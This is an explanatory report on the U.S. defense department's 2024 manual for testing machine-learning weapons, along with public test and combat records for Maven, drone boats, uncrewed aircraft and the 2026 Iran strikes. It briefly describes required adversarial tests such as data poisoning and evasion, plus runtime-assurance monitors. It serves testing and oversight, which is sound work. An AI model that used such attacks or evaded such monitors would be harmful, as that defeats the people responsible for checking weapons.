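The officials who review autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 depend on test results, but until the end of 2024 the department had no binding manual on how to test a machine-learning model. On December 9, 2024, Douglas Schmidt, then director of the operational test office, approved one, along with Instruction 5000.98. Its most important rule is that testers must keep some data that the developer never sees. The manual sets no pass mark or minimum number of trials. It does not apply to generative AI, which produces text or images, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

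Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 covered AI-enabled and autonomous systems on every acquisition pathway, including highly secret programs. The manual used "must" and "will" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for options.

| Stage | Required | Recommended or optional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | Use risk assessments to decide how much to test | None |
| Data | Document the datasets and keep the independent test data from the developer | Make the training, validation and shared test data realistic |
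| Model alone | Name metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall in the test strategy | Test the model by itself, and add to the independent test data over time |
| Whole system | Test how the model works with other components and with its users | None |
| Attacks | Include poisoning, evasion, interrogation and extraction in live-fire testing | Test the model by itself under attack |
| After fielding | Plan the monitoring and set the triggers for new tests | Use particular tools, such as automatic alerts |

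### Deciding how much to test

Suppose the Army is buying a model that finds mobile missile launchers in drone video and marks them for an analyst. Before anyone writes a detailed test plan, the program's test working group makes two risk assessments, which the Department of Defense defines in Instruction 5000.98.

With one method, the group estimates how much independent testing the program needs, based on the decision the results will support and the evidence that already exists. The group could ask for less new testing if the contractor had already run good tests under realistic conditions. With the other, called a mission-based risk assessment, the group identifies the functions the unit's mission depends on, works out how an enemy could disrupt them, and considers the consequences. The group would probably put more effort into measuring misses than false alarms, because a missed launcher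 might fire on troops, while a false alarm might take up a minute of the analyst's time.

The program manager directs and pays for the mission-based assessment. The assessment group includes the service's test agency, users, intelligence staff and, for an AI program, experts in learned models. If the program is on the oversight list, the operational test office is also a member and must approve the resulting test strategy. Otherwise, the strategy is an agreement between the manager and the group, which the manager set up.

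The instruction also requires "scientific rigor", which it defines as including "a predetermined level of confidence". The group therefore has to choose a confidence level before the test, but neither the instruction nor the manual specifies which level to use or what error rate is acceptable.

### Four datasets

The manual divides the data into four sets, according to what people use them for.

| Dataset | Purpose | Does the developer see it? | Do the testers see it? |
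| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Teach the model | Yes | Yes, if the manager secures access |
| Validation | Check learning and adjust settings during development | Yes | Yes, if the manager secures access |
| Test | Check the finished model | Yes | Yes |
| Independent test | Judge the model on cases it has not seen | No | Yes |

Developers and testers share the ordinary test data so that they evaluate the model in the same way. But a developer who can see the test data can fit the model to it without meaning to. If a team builds 20 versions of the launcher finder and delivers the one with the highest score, some of that score will be luck. The ordinary test data may also come from the same source as the training data, as it did when the truck finder passed its test on new desert pictures.

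The independent test data must be realistic and include both familiar and new conditions. For the launcher finder, that could mean some desert video, some forest video and a few corrupted frames. The Department of Defense requires that the independent set have "no common instance" with the other three sets, so it cannot reuse their pictures. It can still include a frame taken half a second after one of theirs, even though a model trained on the earlier frame will easily handle the later one. A careful tester would separate the data by flight or location to avoid this, but the manual does not require it.

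The testers also do not fully control the independent data. The program manager appoints a "trusted agent", who helps the service's test agency choose and withhold the data. The manual has no rule about whom the agent works for, so the agent could be on the manager's own staff.

Testers may use synthetic data, such as computer-generated pictures, for some or all of the independent set. This is tempting for enemy launchers because real pictures of them are scarce. In its February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing, the Department of Defense warns that a model relies on patterns its developers cannot list in advance, and that synthetic pictures may lack those patterns or contain different ones. It suggests comparing the statistical structure of the real and synthetic data, because a large difference points to a flaw in how the synthetic pictures were generated. That check would be especially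 important if the developer and the testers used the same simulator, because a launcher that looked wrong in the training pictures would look wrong in the same way in the test.

The guidebook also shows that some authority over data was still unsettled in early 2025. A separate instruction requires officials to check data and formally accept it for a particular use, but the department had issued no guidance on how to comply. The guidebook expected testers to "insist on" accepting the independent test data themselves.

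### Measuring the model alone

The manual makes testing the model by itself optional, but the test strategy must still specify metrics for it. The strategy must also include data cards and model cards, the fact sheets that the AI office's toolkit only recommended.

The manual names three metrics, and the launcher finder shows why one would not be enough. Suppose the independent test data contains 1,000 objects, including 50 real launchers, and the model flags 60 objects, 40 of them correctly.

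| | Real launcher | Something else | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 40 ÷ 60, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of real launchers that the model finds: 40 ÷ 50, or 80%.
- Accuracy is the share of all objects that the model labels correctly: (40 + 930) ÷ 1,000, or 97%.

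Accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model can find a rare target. A model that flagged nothing would be right about the 950 other objects and score 95% accuracy, but its recall would be zero.

Developers often combine precision and recall into one number called the F1 score, which is 73% for this model. A more cautious model that flagged 38 objects and was right about 32 would have the same F1 score and slightly higher accuracy. It would raise 6 false alarms instead of 20, but miss 18 launchers instead of 10. The Department of Defense points out in its guidebook that commanders usually care which of two such models they get. It advises testers to find out what the developers are trying to maximize and what the contract rewards. It gives the example of a chemical-attack detector that raises too many false alarms to be usable because its maker earns more for detecting attacks.

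Precision also depends on how common launchers are in the test data. Suppose only 5 of every 1,000 objects in the field are launchers. With the same recall and rate of false alarms, the model would find 4 launchers and wrongly flag about 21 other objects. Its precision would drop from 67% to 16%, even though the model itself had not changed.

All of these figures are averages. The guidebook warns that a learned model's failures may be scattered among ordinary cases as well as extreme ones. It recommends a separate search for the worst cases, in which testers or software use each result to choose the next input. A finder with 80% recall overall might miss every launcher parked beside a particular kind of building, and a random sample could easily include no pictures of that situation.

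### How many trials are enough

Testers can work out how many trials they need with a standard formula, though the manual does not include it. Let *R* be the reliability they want to demonstrate, meaning the share of trials in which the system works, and *C* the confidence they want. If the true reliability were exactly *R*, the chance of *n* independent successes in a row would be *R* multiplied by itself *n* times. The testers need enough trials to make that chance no greater than 1 − *C*:

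*R*ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*, so *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(*R*)

To demonstrate 95% reliability with 90% confidence, a system must succeed in 45 trials out of 45 (ln(0.10) ÷ ln(0.95) = 44.9, rounded up). Demonstrating 99% reliability takes 230 trials without a failure, 99.9% takes about 2,300, and each additional nine takes roughly ten times as many.

Only real launchers count as trials when measuring recall, so the test set of 1,000 objects provides just 50 trials. With 40 of those 50 launchers found, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%.

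The formula gives the smallest possible test because it allows no failures. If the testers allow one failure, they need 77 trials instead of 45, or 388 instead of 230. The smallest test also often rejects good systems. A model that is 99% reliable has only a 64% chance of completing 45 trials without a failure.

These counts apply to one model in one set of conditions. If the Army wanted the same assurance in desert and forest, by day and by night, and in clear weather, rain and smoke, it would have to test 12 combinations. If the developer also retrained the model every month, and the testers treated each version as new, they would have to repeat the whole set every month.

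| Reliability, at 90% confidence | One condition | Twelve conditions | Twelve conditions, twelve versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 45 | 540 | 6,480 |
| 99% | 230 | 2,760 | 33,120 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 27,624 | 331,488 |

The testers could spread 45 trials over all 12 conditions, about four in each. If the model succeeded in all of them, they would still have evidence of 95% reliability for that mix of conditions. But four successes out of four demonstrate only 56% reliability in any one condition, so the model could be poor in smoky forests and still pass.

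For ordinary weapons, testers use a method called design of experiments, in which they test only selected combinations of test conditions and estimate the results in between. The Department of Defense cautions in its guidebook that this method assumes performance changes smoothly between tested points, which is often untrue of learned models. The method therefore tends to make these models look more predictable than they are.

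Testers can also count earlier results. Instruction 5000.98 encourages them to combine contractor, developmental and operational data, using statistical methods that update an estimate as evidence arrives. If they accepted 100 flawless contractor trials as equal to their own, they would need only 130 more to reach 230. But they must first decide whether the earlier data qualifies, and reassess it if later changes to the hardware or software could have affected it. Retraining is such a change, so testers might not be able to count the earlier trials when they test a retrained system.

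A computer can quickly run a model on thousands of stored pictures, so even 27,624 trials could be practical if the pictures existed and were independent of one another. Ten frames of the same launcher are closer to one trial than to ten. Live trials each need an aircraft, a range and a realistic launcher, and few programs could afford even 230 of them.

Reusing the independent data is also a problem. If the testers report a score after every monthly retraining, the developer gradually learns which changes raise it, even without seeing the test images. The manual suggests letting the independent set grow over time, which would help, but this step is optional, one that testers "may" include.

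### Testing the weapon with its operators

Once the model is part of a larger system, the Department of Defense makes most of the testing compulsory. Testers must examine how the model interacts with the other components and the users, and what would happen if it made a mistake. They must also consider whether engineers compressed or converted the model to run on different equipment. A model that finds launchers and passed its tests on a large computer may behave differently after engineers shrink it to fit on a drone.

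The service's test agency must also assess whether users can predict what the system will do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and react in time. A user and a model together can perform very differently from the model alone. Suppose the analyst wrongly dismisses 4 of the model's 40 correct flags but catches 15 of its 20 false alarms. Precision rises from 67% to 88%, but recall falls from 80% to 72%. A tired analyst might dismiss more real launchers, and one who trusted the model too much might pass on more false alarms.

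The manual requires testers to characterize "emergent behavior", meaning unexpected behavior caused by how parts of a system interact. But according to the February 2025 guidebook, the AI office had found no ready-made way to measure emergence or how well a system explains itself to its users.

The five ethical principles also became part of a binding test rule. Test agencies have to consider them when they judge a system, and the test strategy must show how the program follows them. The manual refers readers to the AI office's voluntary toolkit for details. Two months later, the Department of Defense acknowledged that measures for the principles were "not well established", and the guidebook's list of the principles leaves out "equitable". CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study of how the department tests AI and autonomous systems, recommended turning principles such as "equitable"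 into performance figures that testers could check.

### Attacks on the model

The Department of Defense put deliberate attacks under live-fire testing, alongside tests of whether a vehicle survives a missile. Testers must include four kinds, which might look like this for the launcher finder:

- Poisoning: someone slips pictures of launchers labeled as trucks into the training data.
- Evasion: the enemy covers its launchers with a pattern that makes the model overlook them.
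- Interrogation: an attacker sends the model many pictures and studies its answers.
- Extraction: an attacker recovers information from the model or its data.

The manual's glossary defines extraction as using AI to retrieve information from data, which could describe normal use as well as an attack. The manual does not specify how strong the attacks should be or how much performance a model may lose. Testers could satisfy the evasion requirement with either a plain tarpaulin or a pattern that experts had designed against the particular model.

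Live-fire rules apply to systems that are critical to the department's operations and can harm forces or disrupt missions. A tool that only marks launchers for an analyst could be argued either way. If the rules do not cover it, testing the model against attacks is optional.

### Watching the model after fielding

The manual requires the program to have triggers for new tests, as Instruction 5000.98 also does, and a plan for noticing changes in the system or its surroundings. The test agencies must make it possible to detect drift in time. The manual also mentions systems that raise an alarm or disengage automatically, and returning to an earlier version of the model.

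Monitoring is harder than testing because test data comes with correct labels and new drone video does not. An analyst may never learn that the finder missed a launcher under some trees. Software can look for indirect signs of errors, such as pictures unlike the training data or a sudden change in the number of flags, but to measure recall again, someone has to label a sample of the new video by hand. The manual does not specify how often to do this.

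A trigger leads to more testing and reporting, but the manual does not require the unit to stop using the model while it waits for the results.

### What the manual does not cover

The Department of Defense focused the manual on supervised learning, in which people give a model examples with the correct answers, because that was the "most mature area" for its test procedures. The manual excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until procedures for them mature, and sets no deadline.

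The exclusion affects more than chatbots. The February 2025 guidebook lists automated defensive weapons, electronic warfare and autonomous vehicle navigation among the uses of reinforcement learning. A drone might use a supervised model to find launchers and a reinforcement learning model to fly. The manual would apply to the first model, but it is unclear how far it would apply to the second. The manual is also not entirely consistent, because it tells testers to plan for "hallucinations", a failure associated mainly with the generative models it excludes.

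The excluded models still need testing under Title 10 and, if they are part of a weapon, under Directive 3000.09. However, most of the detailed AI procedure does not apply to them, including the rules on the four datasets and the compulsory attacks. Some protection remains because Instruction 5000.98 directs program managers to appoint a trusted agent for the test data of AI systems, with no exception for any type of AI.

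The department had not revised the manual by July 2026. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, gave the original date and no changes. Instruction 5000.98, the general rule on operational testing, directs testers to the AI test manual as Manual 5000.97, but the list has no manual with that number. The mistake is easy to fix. Programs that buy general-purpose generative models have had to find other ways to test them.

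### What the guides add

Three sets of guidance fill in some of the detail, and none of them is binding.

The AI office's 2024 test guides cover the model itself, its integration into a larger system, its users, and operational testing. As the Department of Defense summarizes them in its guidebook, they are stricter than the manual in places. The guide on integration advises engineers to finish testing a model by itself before connecting it to anything, a step the manual leaves optional. It also advises them to track each version of the model and its training data, and to retest a model after retraining. The guide on users covers 13 subjects, from workload to trust, and recommends judging the quality of training with ordinary troops instead of engineers or hand-picked "golden" crews. For operational tests, the office suggests focusing on unusual cases and on conditions that are rare in the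 training data.

The February 2025 guidebook is for government teams that do developmental testing, so it applies earlier than the manual, when changing a design is cheaper. It advises on metrics and worst cases, and warns against requirements like "detects targets as well as humans". Such a requirement doesn't specify whether to compare the system with the best person or an average one, or whether to compare typical performance or the worst mistakes.

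The guidebook also describes a design called runtime assurance, which pairs a capable but erratic model with a simpler, more dependable one. A third component switches between them during operation. This can make a drone safer, but testers also have to show that the third component detects when the main model is undependable, that it switches in time, and that the backup can do the job. Parts of the guidebook are already out of date, because it explains military requirements in terms of a process that the department replaced in January 2026, according to DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*.

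The second guidebook, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), came out in September. It covers machines that act physically without continuous human control, whether they use learned models or complicated hand-written rules. It excludes decision aids, so it would not cover the launcher finder unless the Army built the model into a drone that acted on the results. The guidebook notes that responsibility for safety moves from the user toward the designer, developer and tester when no one is steering. It recommends practicing on substitute vehicles, mixing live tests with simulation, and building an assurance case, a structured argument that connects each claim about a system to evidence.

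### Ranges, staff and tools

Following all this advice would take far more resources than most programs have. According to the February 2025 guidebook's summary, the AI office acknowledged in its guide to operational testing that AI systems need more testing than traditional ones and that many programs lack the time, money or people for it. The office concluded that operational tests cannot cover every condition in which troops might use a system.

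Because of the shortage of tools, CNAS recommended that the department supply testers and contractors with common, validated simulation software. Without it, programs build their own, sometimes duplicating one another's work. Shared models of enemy forces and terrain would particularly help the launcher finder's testers, who could try rare combinations without a live flight. However, a simulation is useful only if it is accurate, and it cannot replace the live operational test.

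Testers also have little experience with AI. They have worked with crewed aircraft for generations and know how they tend to fail. CNAS recommended that programs share case studies so that testers could build similar knowledge of AI. It also recommended updating the safety rules for test events, since a crash puts fewer lives at risk when no one is aboard, and better-suited rules could speed up testing. The September guidebook has chapters on gaps in infrastructure and personnel. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) lists courses for testers on AI policy and on planning tests of AI systems.

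### When a contractor withholds the training data

Many of these checks require the company's training data or technical details of its model. The Department of Defense requires program managers to give test agencies access to both. Testers are supposed to help write the contract so that it covers the datasets, the trained model and the methods used to train it. But the manual binds only officials, so a company that never agreed to hand over its data breaks no rule by keeping it. The manual does not tell testers what to do in that case.

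They could still measure how well the launcher finder performs. If they collected new video after the company delivered the model, they could be sure that none of it was in the training data. But they could not check older pictures for overlap or measure how much the test conditions differed from those in training. They also could not inspect the labels for mistakes or look for poisoned examples, so one of the four required attacks would be very hard to test properly.

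Sometimes the government cannot run the model separately from the weapon. The Department of Defense then advises testers to check the whole system for the failures that learned models are prone to, and to rely more on simulation. This takes longer, costs more and makes faults harder to trace. If the system misses a launcher, for example, the fault could lie in the camera, the model or the display.

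A company may have good commercial reasons to refuse to share its data, which can be worth more than the contract. The February 2025 guidebook suggests asking for bids with different levels of data sharing, so that the program can compare the price of the data with the cost of the extra testing it would need without the data. The program has to make this comparison before it signs the contract, because afterward the company has little reason to offer a low price.

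CNAS raised the more basic problem of "hidden AI", meaning learned components that users and testers don't know are there. Program staff cannot ask for training data or apply the manual if they don't know that a system contains a learned model. CNAS recommended that contracts require companies to disclose which parts use AI techniques that raise new testing concerns.

The department updated its general procedures for acquiring technical data in November 2025. According to ExecutiveGov, the program manager is responsible for the intellectual property strategy, and a data manager checks that the company delivers what the contract requires. That check would catch a company that failed to deliver training data required by its contract, but not a contract that omitted this requirement.

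If the launcher finder were on the oversight list, the operational test office could refuse to approve the test plan until the testers had the data. The office would also have to approve any exception to the manual. For a program not on the list, the manual does not specify who can approve an exception. The service's test agency and the program manager, whose office negotiated the contract, would probably decide whether to go ahead without the data.

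## What tests and field use of military AI showed, 2017 to 2026

In December 2017, Project Maven's software was identifying people and cars in drone video from the Middle East. The Defense Department released its first test manual for AI seven years later. By 2026, a platform developed from Maven was helping commanders choose targets in Iran, and the Air Force had ordered uncrewed combat aircraft. The rules for testing such systems are much more extensive than the public record of how well they work. That record consists of a few accuracy figures, accounts of several crashes, some successful trials and a mistaken strike on a school, and official test reports that mostly cover other equipment.

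### What the official reports cover

The operational test office (DOT&E) issued its latest annual report in March 2026. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has chapters on the Navy's MQ-25 and MQ-4C Triton drones and on a family of air-launched drones for the Army. It has no chapter on the best-known military AI, such as Maven, the Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft and the Navy's small drone boats. The office may still have examined them, because its oversight list had 173 systems, many more than the report has chapters.

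The report does show how often weapons in general pass. An "effective" system can carry out its missions, a "suitable" one is reliable and safe enough to use, and a "survivable" one can withstand attack, including hacking.

| Rating | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016 to 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective | 4 of 11 systems (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

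The 2025 sample is too small to prove a decline. If the true share of effective systems were still 53%, four or fewer out of 11 would be rated effective about one year in five. Missing evidence is a more serious problem. In 10 of its 28 system evaluations, DOT&E did not have enough data from early tests to reach a full judgment. It rated the testing itself as adequate in 16 of 26 cases, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Some programs had fielded equipment before any operational test, and others had tested a version that differed from the one troops received. Testing a different version would be an especially easy mistake to make with an AI model that its developer keeps retraining.

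The office also used its power to reject test plans. In fiscal 2025 it approved 87 test plans and 28 broader test strategies, and rejected one of each because the programs had not set aside enough resources to check their simulations against reality. It had also rejected one master plan the year before, according to DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2024. The office's summaries do not name the rejected programs, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them involved AI. DOT&E more often approved plans with conditions, such as requiring testers to try all the intended functions, than rejected them.

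Audits have a similar gap in coverage. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the department's most expensive programs. It assesses the MQ-25, the Orca robot submarine and a medium-sized uncrewed ship individually, but not the Air Force's combat drones. GAO mainly examines cost, schedule and whether the technology is ready. It found that 18 of the 40 programs that joined the middle tier pathway between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies. That pathway also has lighter test requirements, so some of the least proven technology may face less demanding tests. The department agreed to GAO's recommendation that such programs start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately.

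### How accurate Maven was

Maven's first published accuracy figures come from its use in combat. Defense One (2017) reported that the software analyzed video from a ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone, at an undisclosed location. After a few days, it correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time. Just over a week into the trial, after several software updates in the field, accuracy was around 80%. The developers planned more updates before sending it back the next month.

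The trial quickly improved the system, and developers changed the software while analysts were using it on a real battlefield. Some of the improvement may have come from fitting the model to one place and one camera. "Correct 80% of the time" is also ambiguous, because it could mean either precision or recall. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated the higher figure.

In later tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The tasks differed from those in 2017, so this does not mean that Maven had become worse. No public test report gives the number of objects, the type of sensor or the weather, which makes the gap between Maven and the analysts hard to interpret. A model that is less accurate than a person can still be useful if it scans video that nobody would otherwise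 watch. It is more dangerous if analysts start looking only at what it has marked, because they would miss the objects it missed.

There is better evidence that Maven made targeting faster. The corps used the Maven Smart System, which displays the models' detections on a map alongside other intelligence, in exercises in 2023 and 2024. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one with more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) treats the corps' work with Maven as one of the military's successes with commercial technology.

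Counting how many targets a team can process does not show how many are wrong. CSIS concludes that the platform can speed up decisions without any loss of rigor, but its evidence is about time and staffing, and it gives no error rates. A 20-person cell also has far fewer people who might notice a mistake, although software could partly compensate by putting the relevant information on one screen.

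### Growth and a classified evaluation

The department expanded Maven without publishing further accuracy figures. In December 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over the parts that analyze imagery, and in November 2023 that work became a program of record, meaning one with its own place in the defense budget. The Maven Smart System had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir, which builds the system, claims that the number of users doubles every six months, and CSIS extrapolates from that claim to estimate that it had about 80,000 a year later.

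On March 9, 2026, the Deputy Secretary ordered that the Smart System also become a program of record. By September every combatant command was using it, and officials were adding logistics and budget data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now received them within minutes, with possible targets already marked.

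The main outside check in this period was a joint evaluation of NGA's integration of Maven by the inspectors general of the department and NGA. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department's Inspector General had chosen to start it (*Watchdogs move to evaluate NGA's Maven integration*). The evaluators finished in February 2026, but their report is classified, and Department of War OIG (2026) includes no redacted version.

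The NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) nevertheless includes a summary. The evaluators examined how effectively NGA had integrated Maven into its own work and fielded it to the rest of the military. They found "significant progress", in line with department policy. They also found that NGA had no formal process for deciding which Maven capabilities to develop, standardize and maintain, a finding they described as outside the scope of their review. They recommended only that NGA write such a process, with milestones, a plan for upkeep and a way for users to submit requests.

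Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* lists that recommendation as open. The recommendation resembles the one from the Inspector General's 2022 evaluation of Maven's contracts, which found that the team had never written down its metrics and procedures. Neither the joint evaluation's public summary nor its recommendation mentions an error rate. The classified text may include error rates, but the stated objective concerned integration, and an agency can integrate a tool well without knowing how often it is wrong. The joint evaluation covered NGA's side of Maven, so it may have left out much of how commanders use the Smart System.

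### Drone boats off California

In July 2025 the Navy held a test off California to demonstrate its best autonomous boats. One stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another boat hit its side, jumped over the deck and landed back in the water. Rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea, made the two boats. Reuters, which obtained videos of the crash, also reported that a few weeks earlier a BlackSea vessel under tow had suddenly accelerated, capsizing the support boat towing it and throwing that boat's captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.

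A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that a combination of software failures and human error caused both accidents. One problem was a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. Testing the boat and the software separately might not have revealed this problem, which supports the department's rule that testers examine the whole system as well as its parts.

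The tests had a consequence. The Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for them, indefinitely paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of autonomy software, according to two people familiar with the matter. The Pentagon did not confirm the pause or explain the accidents, and L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Navy's drone-boat office was also under review because of a series of setbacks. (The Navy had already dismissed the admiral in charge, but after its own inspector general substantiated a complaint against him, not because of the crashes.)

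The test interrupted work with one software supplier, but the overall program continued, and no pause in buying the boats themselves became public. The Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month, and in August the same office began accepting proposals for larger attack craft.

### Small drones at Eglin and elsewhere

Two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed during Air Force tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in November 2025, according to Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. One fell 8,000 feet and the other went into a spiral. The evidence is stronger than it is for the boats, because Reuters had an Air Force summary of the tests and Air Force Special Operations Command confirmed that the demonstration took place. The cause of the crashes is not public, so they can't be counted as failures of AI.

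DroneXL (2025) pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $50 million contract for more Altius drones on the day of the crashes. The timing shows that officials didn't wait for the result, but not that they ignored it, since they must have settled the purchase beforehand.

Anduril replied that test failures were "a natural – and intentional – part" of development and that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. Reuters could not determine how many of its test flights had failed. Without that number, the public cannot tell whether two crashes are alarming, as they would be in five flights, or quite normal for a cheap drone, as they might be in 500. The public also lacks a failure rate for another Anduril aircraft, the Ghost X, a small uncrewed helicopter that fell out of control during Army training in Germany in January 2025. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed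 Altius and Ghost-X tests* describes both failures and notes that the company has sent hundreds of drones to Ukraine, about 100 of them Altius models.

The company's software did better in a different trial that month. The Army chose Lattice, Anduril's command system, to direct weapons against drones after a test in which it reportedly had a perfect record. OECD's *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations* (2025) collects the news coverage. The Army was right to test the system before selecting it, but how much the result proves depends on the number of targets. Ten hits out of ten, for example, would demonstrate only 79% reliability at 90% confidence. Anduril's account of its setbacks, published the same month, included problems in testing Lattice.

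### The Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft

The Air Force wants its Collaborative Combat Aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters and take orders from their pilots. It tested two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. On April 6, 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026).

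General Atomics and the Air Force reviewed the YFQ-42A crash together and found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity. The company changed the software and resumed flights after six weeks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that the autopilot handles basic flying and is separate from the mission autonomy software, or "AI pilot", which turns a person's general instructions into maneuvers. The fault was therefore in more conventional software than the AI pilot.

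This is the clearest public example of a test that worked. A flight revealed a fault, the aircraft stopped flying, engineers found the cause, and the fix came before any squadron depended on it. However, the builder and the customer conducted the review themselves, and no outside investigator has published an assessment. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the program, stressed that the pause had not delayed it. While the YFQ-42A was grounded, ordinary airmen rather than test pilots flew several sorties with the YFQ-44A to work out how to operate and maintain such aircraft in a war.

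On June 17, less than four weeks after flights resumed, the Air Force ordered both aircraft into production. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* puts the order at 150 or more by the end of the decade. The contracts covered final development as well as production, so the Air Force committed to building the aircraft before development was finished. In September, the Air Force raised its goal to at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*).

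The Air Force had not yet chosen an AI pilot. It gave production options to Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace, and Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* says they are still competing. The wider pool has six suppliers, and the Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* presents the arrangement as a way to develop software quickly and keep companies competing. The arrangement could also make it easier to replace a bad supplier. But the same airframe could behave differently in combat with a different AI pilot, so testers would have to judge each combination of airframe and pilot separately.

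Jacob Miller, a former product manager at one of the three suppliers, Shield AI, alleged that the company fired him for raising concerns about air safety, according to Reuters. His allegation is about the company's conduct and is not a test result for the combat aircraft.

In the latest public result, reported on December 2, 2026, a YFQ-42 successfully launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal bay (Singsit (2026), in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*). A clean launch is necessary for combat, but it mainly tests the bay, the release mechanism and the missile. It provides little evidence of whether the AI pilot would find the right aircraft or respond well to losing its radio link. DOT&E has acknowledged that it cannot yet test uncrewed systems as fully as it would like, and lists them among the areas where the department must close gaps in its test capabilities.

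### AI and the 2026 strikes on Iran

The largest known use of AI in American targeting began on February 28, 2026, with the air and missile campaign against Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the military relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. CSIS reports that the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. According to The Decoder, the system included Claude, an Anthropic language model, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

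A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't measure the time spent on each target, because many people worked on them at once and staff may have prepared some long before the war. But at that rate, rechecking every target the same day would have required a large staff.

On the first day, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The attack killed at least 165 civilians, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). The building had once been part of the Iranian military base next door, which American forces were also attacking. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. A US official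 and another person confirmed the main finding to The Washington Post (2026), which described the cause as a probable intelligence error on the target list.

Later reports described two more failures. According to The Decoder's account of a Los Angeles Times investigation, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and written a note, but the people choosing targets missed it because the military's systems were not connected. In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about old intelligence, and that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck it. The department had not released its findings by then, and The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes growing calls for it to do so.

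These accounts are compatible, and they describe bad data and human error. The record was old, a correction existed but did not reach the right people, and someone decided not to act on a general warning. No published finding attributes the error to a model mistaking a school for a military building. Just Security also describes the core finding as a targeting error caused by outdated coding in the intelligence agency's data.

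The public does not know whether Maven or Claude put the school on the target list, moved it up the list or had nothing to do with it. A model that ranks targets from a database will repeat the database's mistakes, and it can do so for hundreds of targets before anyone has checked the first. If CNN's sources are right, the software's warning worked and the people in charge overrode it, perhaps because they had committed to a pace that left no time for checking. System logs could show who or what nominated the school, but finding out why officers dismissed the warnings would require interviewing them.

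To find this problem, testers would have had to plant outdated records in a realistic target list and see whether a team working at wartime speed removed them. It is not publicly known whether anyone ran such a test before the war. A test of Maven's image recognition would have missed the problem, even with perfect independent data.

The strike led to a formal investigation but no announced limit on the software. The order to make the Smart System a program of record came nine days after the school was hit. In March, NGA's inspector general began work on a "management alert" about the agency's support to targeting. The alert's background and objective are classified, so it is unclear whether it concerns Minab or Maven.

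### Which results had consequences

The table counts the public cases by whether a result delayed, changed or stopped the system.

| Case | Documented delay, change or stop | Who acted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maven's first combat trial, 2017 | Yes, software updates during the trial | Its developers |
| Maven compared with analysts | None known | No one known |
| Ghost X fall, 2025 | None known | No one known |
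| Navy drone boats, 2025 | Yes, a paused software contract | The unit that had bought the software |
| Altius crashes, 2025 | None known | No one known |
| Lattice counter-drone test, 2025 | No, the Army selected it | The Army |
| YFQ-42A crash, 2026 | Yes, a six-week pause and new software | The Air Force and the manufacturer |
| YFQ-42 missile launch, 2026 | None known | No one known |
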